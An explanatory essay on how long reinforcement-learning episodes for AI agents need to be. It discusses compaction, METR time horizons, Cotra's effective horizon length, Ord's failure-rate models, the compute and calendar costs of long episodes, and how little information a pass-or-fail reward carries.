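An agent that runs for days will usually produce and read more text than fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Compaction lets it continue. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its goal, what it has done and what remains. The software then replaces the earlier text with this summary. Files on disk don't change, but the agent may lose details that the summary omits, such as why an earlier approach failed.

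Suppose the agent in the 29-hour example reads three tokens of tool output for every token it writes, so that 20 million tokens enter its context. If the software summarizes the context whenever it reaches 800,000 tokens, reducing it to 50,000, it does so 26 times in the episode. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a mistake in an early summary can persist to the end.

Notes in files can make agents less dependent on summaries. In the port of Bun, newly started agents could read the translation guide and a table of rules for managing memory. Reviewers were deliberately shown only the code changes and not the reasoning behind them, which made them less likely to accept the writer's assumptions.

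METR often has to restart evaluation runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, which is one reason its evaluations take at least one to two weeks instead of a day. Long runs are much more likely to be interrupted by such failures. If faults occur at random, once every 100 hours on average, a 29-hour run has a 75% chance of finishing without one, while the 27-day run in the table has a chance of less than 1 in 500. A run that long is therefore only practical if the software regularly saves the agent's context and files, so that a fault loses minutes or hours of work instead of the whole attempt.

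### What counts as one episode?

Since an episode lasts from the instruction to the final score, compaction doesn't end it, and neither does a restart from a saved state. A restart from the beginning is a new episode. With many agents, the length of an episode depends on which piece of work receives the score. The port of Bun could count as thousands of episodes or as one:

| Unit | What the score would judge | Approximate running time |
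| --- | --- | --- |
| One context window | One agent's translation or review of a file | Under half an hour |
| One session | One workflow, such as fixing all compiler errors | 5 to 21 hours |
| One project | The finished program | 264 hours |

Only the last running time comes from Sumner. The first is based on the assumption that 16 loops of writing, reviewing and correcting ran throughout the two days of translation, which gives about half an hour per file, shared among several agents. The second is an average for 50 workflows over 11 days, with one to four running at a time.

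The 264-hour figure is also not the length of an autonomous episode, because Sumner kept changing the agents' instructions. To test whether agents could do the port alone, an evaluator would have to fix the instructions at the start and score the program at the end, even if the agents went through thousands of context windows in between.

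## Must training episodes be as long as the tasks?

To train an agent to do a port like Bun's without Sumner, a developer could run 264-hour episodes and score the finished programs. It could instead train the agent on half-hour translations and day-long repair sessions, and hope the skills carry over to whole projects.

### What short episodes leave out

The main argument for long episodes is that the results of some decisions take a long time to appear. Suppose an agent has to design a program and then keep adding features to it. A quick design takes one hour, after which each feature takes two hours. A careful design takes six hours, after which each feature takes one. In an eight-hour episode, the agent finishes three features with the quick design and only two with the careful one. In 40 hours, it finishes 19 with the quick design and 34 with the careful one. If the outcome reward counts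 finished features, training on eight-hour episodes teaches the agent to choose the quick design, which is much worse over a 40-hour week.

Short episodes also give an agent little practice at tracing early mistakes and recovering from them. An agent that uses faulty data in its first hour, for example, may find out only when an experiment gives strange results days later. But a developer could save a half-finished project with a hidden fault in it and start a short episode from there.

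A shortcut for training agents to choose a research direction is harder to find, because it may not be clear until the project ends whether the choice was good. The agents that had six days to answer the questions of two unpublished papers made this kind of choice when they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day.

Dividing the work among agents only partly solves the problem. The agents that do the pieces can train on short episodes, but an agent that plans a month-long project has to wait for the project's result to learn whether the plan was good, even if it writes little itself.

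AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says developers train mostly on short tasks because they are easy to grade and take little time or computation. Practising on a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. The post also argues that people use general abilities such as memory, organisation and planning to treat a big project as a series of smaller goals. An agent would still have to acquire these abilities somehow.

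### Cotra's effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave this question its first formal treatment. Ajeya Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her estimate depended partly on the effective horizon length. AI Futures Project quotes a definition of this as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, which are roughly seconds of experience at human speed, though a computer can process that experience much faster.

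Her formula for the training computation is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $F$ is the number the model performs per subjective second, and $H$ is the effective horizon length. $P$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that determine how much more data a larger model needs. The term $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points, each lasting one effective horizon, so doubling $H$ doubles the computation.

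Cotra gave the example of a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 100 billion operations per subjective second. With her constants, $K$ = 1,700 and $\alpha$ = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hour-long data points. Training on them takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. If one minute of play were enough to tell a better version from a worse one, the training would cost about $3 million.

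For transformative AI, she considered three ranges of horizon length:

| Case | Effective horizon length | Median | Median training computation (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

(Cotra's text puts the lower end of the long case at 8.8 hours. This seems to be a slip, since she says that all three ranges span a factor of 1,000.)

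These weeks and years count every hour, not just working hours, so a work-month of 167 hours is about 600,000 seconds and falls in the medium case. The 910-hour benchmark horizon projected for March 2028 is 3.3 million seconds, near the bottom of the long case. But a task's length equals its effective horizon only if the model learns nothing useful before the task ends. Cotra gives the counterexample of OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota, which played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes. The bot's excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

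She took the long case seriously because she thought transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. Training might therefore need equally long trials to show which of two similar models learned better.

She also gave several reasons why the horizon could be shorter. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic from small numbers can apply them to much larger ones, and other skills might extend in the same way. A long-term strategy may be simple enough to learn from a few long examples, even if carrying it out requires a lot of practice on short tasks. Sometimes the agent has to act only at the start, and its environment can then run using little compute until the result is clear.

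In one of Cotra's calculations, the average training horizon depends heavily on how much of the data goes to short skills. The calculation assumes that a model needs skills with horizons of one second, ten seconds and so on, up to a billion seconds. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, with the longest skills getting whatever is left. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and about 4.4 years if it is 20%. The 80% case describes a model that needs very few long examples because most of what it learns from short ones carries over to longer skills.

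Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and later work did not remove that uncertainty. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concluded, on what it called weak evidence, that the length can't be used in practice to estimate training computation. The length is hard to measure, and a model can do most of its learning on shorter or related tasks, so using the full task length overestimates the computation needed. In the comments on the post, its author leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long problems into shorter ones. He also pointed out that a person learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback long before the company succeeds or fails.

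### Longer horizons from fewer errors

Task horizons could also lengthen without any skill that is specific to long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a 40-hour task and a 25% chance on an 80-hour one, because it has to get through two 40-hour stretches in a row.

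In this model, halving the error rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, and the agent could learn to make fewer errors by training on tasks of any length. To extend its horizon from 40 hours to 910, the agent would have to cut its rate of fatal errors from one per 58 hours of human time to one per 1,310.

But short episodes would become a poor way to achieve this. On eight-hour tasks, the same improvement would raise the success rate from 87% to 99.4%. Near the end of training, only about six episodes in 1,000 would fail, and a model learns little from an outcome reward when nearly every attempt gets the same score. A developer would then have a reason to use longer or harder tasks even if long tasks required no special skill.

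Ord thought the model's good fit to METR's early data suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. It was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would have put it below 1%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord noted that the slower fall could also arise because the data combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

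### The misfit for Claude Opus 4.5

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

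Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks, compared with long ones, than it would have with a constant failure rate. One explanation is that its failure rate falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent might often misunderstand a task at the start but rarely fail after a good beginning. Ord accepted this explanation for agents in general in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve whose failure rate can change during a task, and the best fit for every model was a falling rate. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its estimated rate fell about as fast as other agents', which would not explain its unusually large gap.

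The same gap can arise even if an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose Opus 4.5 had a half-life of 37 minutes on half of the tasks and 780 hours on the other half. Its success rate over all tasks would be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured. On longer tasks, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half, so the overall failure rate seems to fall. This example is extreme, but METR found that GPT-5 always passed some tasks of about its horizon length and always failed others.

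Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. A curve of the kind METR fits can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however accurately METR measures the curve.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, passing a task in both of two attempts is as likely as passing a task twice as long in one attempt. If the rate falls during a task, two passes are as likely as one pass on a task more than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five frontier models on METR's first suite, the results suggested a rising rate. On the second suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

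A rising failure rate would support long training episodes, since it would mean that agents struggle with something that appears only late in a task. But Zhao's test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, and the results could also mean that the time humans take is an imprecise measure of difficulty. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations. The ratio of 0.09 is good evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show how long training episodes should be.

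### Published episode lengths

Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the length of their training episodes. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave METR access to data about its training, but most of the key evidence in METR's report is redacted. The published figures come mainly from research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and much of that research uses small models.

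These researchers usually limit an episode by number of turns (a turn is one message from the model and the reply from its tools), context window size or running time. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trains models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to repair software. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains the 4-billion-parameter model on similar work, without compaction. *ThunderSync* (2026) and *Li²SAO* (2026), both aimed at more efficient training, allow more turns. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) uses a time limit.

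| Work | Limits on one training episode |
| --- | --- |
| *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection* | 100 turns; context of 131,072 tokens |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 100 turns; 131,072 tokens in total |
| *ThunderSync* | 300 turns; context of 131,072 tokens; the model can write 16,384 tokens |
| *Li²SAO* | 300 turns; one hour; context of 128,000 tokens, with compaction |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 30 minutes; any number of turns |

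At the rough rates from the port of Bun, an hour of running time corresponds to about two and a half hours of human programming, and 16,384 written tokens to about nine minutes, both far less than a work-week.

A time limit can also affect what the agent learns. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, an attempt that runs out of time gets zero reward, which could teach an agent to finish early. Finishing early is sensible on short tasks but could be a bad habit on a six-day project.

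Some methods let an agent work beyond its context window without shortening the episode. *ECHO* (2026) divides an attempt into segments that each fit into the window, but the model still learns from every segment based on the result of the whole attempt. *KLong* (2026) targets tasks that would overflow the window and include long-running experiments. Both suggest that researchers who want agents to do longer work also see a need for longer episodes.

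A model can also learn about long tasks before reinforcement learning begins. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, describes an intermediate training stage that extended the context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens and focused on long-context data from agent work. Reinforcement learning followed, first on reasoning and then on agent tasks. If that data includes records of long projects, the model can learn from them without running new episodes of the same length.

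These limits of an hour or less applied to models other than GPT-6 Astra, most of them much smaller, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on far longer episodes. Comparing the limits with Astra's 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that short training is enough.

### From short tasks to longer ones

Experiments that train on short tasks and test on longer or harder ones give more direct evidence. *h1* (2025) joined school-level maths problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier ones, then trained a model on short chains and lengthened them in stages. A model that solves each problem 80% of the time should complete a chain of ten about 11% of the time. At 95% per problem, it should complete the chain about 60% of the time, so better accuracy on individual problems greatly improves performance on long chains.

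However, *h1* found that accuracy on single problems did not fully explain success on chains. The model also had to learn to use its earlier results, and training on chains improved this. The gains extended to harder problems that the researchers had not built as chains, including some from the AIME, a competition for American school students. So a developer can build long training tasks from short ones, but the model may still need to train on the long ones. Maths chains are also much tidier than research, because each problem has a definite answer and the order is fixed.

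*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a small agent model to reason over long texts, then tested whether this skill carried over to two benchmarks that require web research. After 50 training steps, scores rose by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7 points on BrowseComp. The paper calls these results preliminary. They suggest that an agent can practise keeping track of a lot of text, which is part of what long work requires, without long agent episodes, but they provide less evidence about planning.

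Studies that train agents directly also tend to start with short episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents that work with text and images, in episodes of 75 or more tool calls. The agents wasted long, expensive episodes early in training, so the researchers lengthened episodes in stages. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) also trained in stages. Its agents did well in the kinds of environment they had trained in, but the paper described transfer to new environments and training on longer, more realistic tasks as open problems.

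None of these experiments comes close to training on tasks that take hours and testing on tasks that take weeks. A developer could run a better test by giving two copies of a model the same training computation, one entirely in one-hour episodes and the other in a mix of one-hour and 40-hour episodes. If both did equally well on new tasks that take a work-month, the longer episodes would be unnecessary at that scale.

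Until someone publishes such a result, the most plausible answer is that agents learn most skills in short episodes and use a smaller number of long ones to learn planning and choice of direction. Even a few long episodes can make up most of the training time. If a developer ran 99 one-hour tasks for every work-month task, the long task would account for 63% of the total human time.

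## What do longer episodes cost in compute and calendar time?

A developer can estimate the computation for long training episodes from three numbers: the model's active parameters, the tokens in an episode and the number of episodes. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, in many large models only a fraction of the total. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on it takes about six: two to run the model over the token again and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

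$$C = (2 + 6) \times P \times N \times E$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters, $N$ the tokens per episode and $E$ the number of episodes. With 100 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens per episode and a million episodes, training takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

For comparison, I assume a very large training run in which 100,000 processors each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, a total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The next table converts tokens to human time at roughly 115,000 tokens per hour, the rate from the port of Bun.

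| Human time of the task | Tokens per episode | Operations for a million episodes | Share of the comparison run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 920,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 0.2% |
| 87 hours | 10 million | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| 870 hours | 100 million | 8 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| 2,000 hours | 230 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 53% |

The token counts are at least plausible, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also concludes that tasks at the limit of frontier systems' abilities would take more than a million output tokens per episode. On this simple estimate, a developer could run a million episodes nearly as long as the 910 hours projected for March 2028. But the formula omits several costs, some of them larger than the one it includes.

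### What the formula omits

If an agent reads three tokens of tool output for every token it writes, the model has to process four times as many tokens as the agent writes, both during the episode and in training.

The formula also leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the earlier ones in its context. In a conventional model with 80 layers, each 10,240 numbers wide (about 100 billion parameters), attention takes as many operations as everything else once the context reaches about 61,000 tokens. If compaction keeps the context between 50,000 and 800,000 tokens, with an average of about 425,000, attention raises the total computation about eightfold. Without compaction, the increase would be larger because the context would keep growing, and doubling the length of a long episode would nearly quadruple the computation for attention. Many newer models use forms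 of attention that need less computation, so eightfold is towards the high end.

A research agent also launches experiments. One 12-hour experiment on eight processors takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, 17 times the formula's total for the whole 10-million-token episode. The next table adds these uses of compute one at a time for a million episodes of that length, assuming two such experiments in each.

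| Costs included | Operations | Share of the comparison run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written tokens only | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Tool output as well | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| Conventional attention as well | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 74% |
| Two experiments per episode as well | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 154% |

If a more efficient design cut the compute used for attention tenfold, the third row would fall to about 5 × 10²⁵, but the experiments would still take 2.8 × 10²⁶. A developer could use smaller experiments, though an agent that practises only on small ones may learn less about planning large ones. Long episodes look feasible for programming tasks, which need few experiments, but the compute needed for research tasks depends mostly on what the agents are allowed to run.

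The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of processor time, because a model generates tokens one after another, which uses processors less efficiently than training does. Suppose processors reach 40% of their maximum speed in training but only 5% in generation. Generation then takes 73% of the processor time despite being only a quarter of the operations, and the whole job takes 2.75 times as long as it would at 40% throughout.

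Tool environments need a different kind of compute, since they run mostly on ordinary processors. Writing 10 million tokens at 80 per second takes 35 hours, so a million episodes need 35 million hours of environment time. To finish them in 60 days, a developer would have to run about 24,000 environments at once. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) lists these environments and their processor requirements among the main engineering issues in reinforcement learning, along with matching the speed of generation to that of training.

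### How many attempts does each task need?

The million episodes are also an assumption, and they may cover far fewer than a million tasks because developers may attempt each task many times. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, informally estimates that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at one hard programming task, at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 of computation per task. One commenter thought the number of attempts was 10 to 100 times too low, because developers would probably want about 100 updates with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts. A million episodes would cover 10,000 tasks at 100 attempts each, but only 100 tasks at 10,000 attempts each.

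At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the simple formula gives a cost of about $11 for a 10-million-token episode. A thousand attempts would cost $11,000, and running two experiments in each attempt would add $384,000. When running a task costs this much, it makes sense to spend more on designing it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a choice between a few carefully built tasks with informative scores and many automatically generated ones with weaker scores. Longer episodes strengthen the case for carefully built tasks, because a misleading score wastes everything the developer spent on the attempt.

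### How many updates fit into a training phase?

More processors can run more episodes at once, but they can't make a week-long episode finish in a day. If every update has to wait for new episodes from the current model, an episode's running time limits how many updates fit into a training phase. The table doesn't include the time the updates take.

| Running time of each episode | Updates in 60 days | Updates in 270 days |
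| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1,440 | 6,480 |
| 1 day | 60 | 270 |
| 1 week | 8 | 38 |
| 27 days | 2 | 10 |

The last row is the estimated running time of a 910-hour research task. With a million episodes and only two updates, each update would draw on half a million attempts, which would make it very precise. But reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what the model already does some of the time. After an update, the model may try approaches it almost never tried before, and the next update can reinforce the best of those. Two updates allow little of this, however many episodes each uses.

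Extending the training phase only partly offsets the effect of longer episodes. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Extending a 60-day phase to nine months allows 4.5 times as many updates, but going from day-long to week-long episodes makes each episode seven times as long.

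### Waiting for the slowest episode

Episodes of the same task can also differ greatly in length, and an update that uses a whole batch has to wait for its slowest episode. Suppose a developer runs 100 episodes at a time, and each has a 95% chance of taking 10 hours and a 5% chance of taking 40. The average is 11.5 hours, but 99.4% of batches contain at least one 40-hour episode. Almost every update therefore takes 40 hours. At that rate, the developer can make 36 updates in 60 days, and the episode slots are idle about 71% of the time.

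Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while episodes begun by its earlier versions are still running. When an episode ends, another starts immediately in its slot with the newest model, and the training software updates the model each time 100 episodes have finished. In this example, updates happen every 11.5 hours on average, so 125 fit into 60 days, 3.5 times as many as before. The gain depends on how much episode lengths vary. If every episode took 10 hours, there would be almost no waiting to remove.

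The disadvantage is that the model learns partly from outdated behaviour. By the end of a 40-hour episode, it has changed three or four times, and the current version might no longer make the choices in that episode. The software can correct for this by multiplying each action's effect on the update by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the action under the current model}}{\text{probability under the version that chose it}}$$

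An action whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% gets a weight of 1.5. An exact correction for a whole episode would multiply the weights of all its actions, and 100 actions with a weight of 1.5 would give about 4 × 10¹⁷. A few episodes could then dominate the update. Developers can instead weight each action separately and cap the weights, which keeps the update stable but makes the correction approximate. The approximation gets worse as episodes lengthen, because more updates happen during each episode.

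Asynchronous training can also teach an agent to hurry, because fast episodes finish first and the earliest updates use only those, even if slower episodes reach better results. If the software discards episodes that are more than two updates old, the agent in this example never learns from a 40-hour episode. Giving slow episodes extra weight can offset the early bias, but it has no effect on discarded episodes.

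A developer can train on more recent data by pausing unfinished episodes at each model update, saving their text and files, and letting the updated model continue from there. The early actions in a 40-hour episode are still outdated, but the last ones come from a recent version. After each interruption, the new version has to reread the saved context because the stored calculations came from the old weights. Rereading 425,000 tokens takes about 1% of the computation in a 10-million-token episode, before counting attention. A few interruptions add little computation, but hourly ones over 35 hours would add more than a third.

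Branching from a saved state saves more time. If a developer saves a 40-hour project at hour 32 and runs four different endings, the total running time is 64 hours, compared with 160 for four complete attempts. Later batches can start from a store of such states and finish in eight hours, so the developer can make 180 updates in 60 days, compared with 36 using full-length episodes. However, the four endings share the first 32 hours, so comparing them doesn't show whether the project began well. The saved states also go out of date as the model learns to make different early decisions.

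Agents can shorten episodes by working while their experiments run. METR informally observed that agents allowed to manage several experiments in parallel used their token budget about twice as fast as agents limited to one machine.

### Will longer episodes slow progress?

If developers need longer episodes for longer tasks, each score takes more computation, so one might expect progress on agents to slow. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why this has not happened. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replies in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that developers may be using their processors far more efficiently, since fixing one serious bug can save more computation than longer tasks consume. He adds that agents can improve through traits such as persistence, which may not require much more computation. METR found, as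 Infobae also reports, that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which is consistent with Goedecke's reply. But I think a better reply is that longer tasks may not need longer episodes. If agents learn most skills in short episodes, the average computation per score need not rise in proportion to the task horizon.

Compute can limit progress even if episodes stay short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a model in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. As a test, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and finds a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and horizon. This supports a direct effect of compute on the horizon, but it is weaker evidence that algorithmic progress also depends on compute growth,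 because models in the same family share most of their algorithms.

Under the proportional model, growth in the benchmark horizon would slow substantially if training runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training times. If that third disappeared at the start of 2027 and nothing replaced it, a four-month doubling time for the horizon would become six months. The horizon in March 2028 would be about 400 hours instead of 910. Developers could make up the difference with more processors. The acceleration at Anthropic also suggests the proportional model is too strict.

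### What it costs to run an agent near its limit

Running an agent also gets more expensive as its tasks approach the limit of its ability. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord defines an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. He took his figures from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending.

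| Worker | Cheapest cost per hour of human time | Cost on longer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its horizon stops growing much |
| GPT-5 | About $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, the cost of one attempt rises from about $10 to $240 while the task gets only 2.7 times as long. At o3's full horizon, an attempt costs $525 and fails half the time, so a success costs about $1,050 if the developer keeps trying similar tasks. These costs matter for training because attempts near the limit of an agent's ability are most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures to learn from.

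Ord calls his evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, so the estimates may be several times too high. Ord still expects real applications to lag increasingly behind METR's trend, because agents would be impractically expensive when they first reached a new horizon.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the cost of doing larger tasks from a rise in cost relative to a person doing the same task. An agent that always costs a tenth as much as Ord's engineer would cost $24 for a 2-hour task and $480 for a 40-hour one, but it would be equally good value for both. An agent's rising cost would support Ord's conclusion only if it also rose as a fraction of the engineer's.

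Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops fast. It is a reply to a different post, in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer outputs useful. Falling prices answer the worry about tasks agents can already do, but they help less with training at the frontier, where the developer has to pay for the attempts before prices have fallen.

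METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvements, measures the same problem in dollars and includes the cost of experiments. METR published the first results in July 2026, for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%.

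Each agent could use 32 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while METR's estimate implies that a person with $10,000 would have made it about 4% faster. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300, GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and two older models made no real improvement at any budget. These horizons depend heavily on how much a person is assumed to spend for each improvement. If a 1% improvement cost a person only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

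In most runs, experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup was inefficient because agents had constant access to all the processors and ran many experiments they may not have needed. The result still supports the earlier estimate that experiments can cost far more than tokens. A million training episodes like these would cost $10 billion, so a developer could probably afford thousands but not a million.

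### Spending inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers already use a lot of agent computation. The figures below value one researcher's daily use at the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the April and June amounts off OpenAI's chart. The August amounts come from OpenAI's first report and the later ones from its second, and TechRadar supplied the September comparison.

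| Month in 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | About $50 | Not given |
| June | About $150 | Not given |
| August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Agents' running time also grew, but apparently more slowly than spending. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In October it used 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae. The median bill rose 16-fold from June to October alone, so an hour of agent time seems to have become more expensive, perhaps because researchers switched to larger models or gave agents more to read.

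The October figures also give a minimum price for that hour. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $2,400, so the average across all researchers was at least $3,260. If the 5.7 workdays are also an average, an hour of running time cost at least $71 at list prices. OpenAI's own cost is probably much lower, since list prices have to cover more than processor time.

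These amounts show how much OpenAI is willing to let its researchers use, but not how productively they use it. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it is striking because OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress. OpenAI also says that people remain a core part of the research process, which means that somebody is directing the work during much of this running time.

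Some of that work could reduce the cost of long training episodes. OpenAI has already paid to generate the tokens and run the experiments, so training on records of that work would require only the six operations per parameter in the formula, plus attention. But the records would lack the automatic score that a training task has, and many would include a person's corrections, so a developer would have to decide which results were good and how much credit the agent deserved for each.

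## How much can a model learn from one long episode?

Even if a long episode is scored automatically, a model may learn little from it. A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, whether the episode takes ten minutes or ten weeks.

Most rewards carry less than one bit, because a result that was easy to predict adds little. Dwarkesh Patel uses the standard formula for the information in a two-way outcome:

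$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $H$ is the average number of bits per episode. At 50% success, $H$ is one bit. At 1% success, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, and each failure carries 0.014 bits, so $H$ is 0.08 bits. $H$ is also 0.08 bits at 99% success, where failures are rare and carry 6.6 bits each.

### Ord's comparison with learning from text

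In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text and then sees the right answer, so it can learn something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails gets less than one bit in total. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on the hardest tasks agents can do offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

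The million episodes of 10 million tokens each in the cost estimate above would provide at most a million bits in total. At 3 bits per token, a model could get as much from 330,000 tokens of text, or about three novels. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who objects that an agent trained on month-long projects would get only "one bit of learning per month".

A small experiment in bledden's *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* supports the arithmetic. It used 60 training runs to compare ways of teaching a model to memorise a random number. With 1,024 possible numbers, a model shown the answer gets 10 bits at once, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average. The runs showed the predicted gap. But memorising a random number is the least favourable case for reinforcement learning, because nothing the model already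 knows can help it guess.

### Objections to counting bits

Reinforcement learning works much better in practice than one would expect from these numbers. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) points out that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. His best evidence is a comparison with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation gives the model something to learn from at every token, so judging by bits alone, one would expect much faster progress, yet Beren says it works less well than reinforcement learning. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that most of the information in a text concerns details of wording that don't affect whether the task succeeds, while the reward carries information only about success.

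Ord also concedes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of what it learns from a hastily written internet comment is of little use. Dwarkesh adds that text rarely shows a model how to correct its own mistakes, but the model can learn this from its own attempts.

These are good reasons not to read a million-to-one difference in information as a million-to-one difference in learning, but they don't remove the limit. Beren accepts that reinforcement learning can make only changes that take few bits, so a model must already succeed some of the time before it can improve this way. He thinks this is why developers first train models on large amounts of text that resembles agent work. Ord expects the shortage of information to affect breadth more than depth, so a model can become very good at the tasks it trains on while improving little at others. If he is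 right, training on long software engineering episodes will improve models less at other kinds of long work than pretraining improved them at subjects nobody had targeted.

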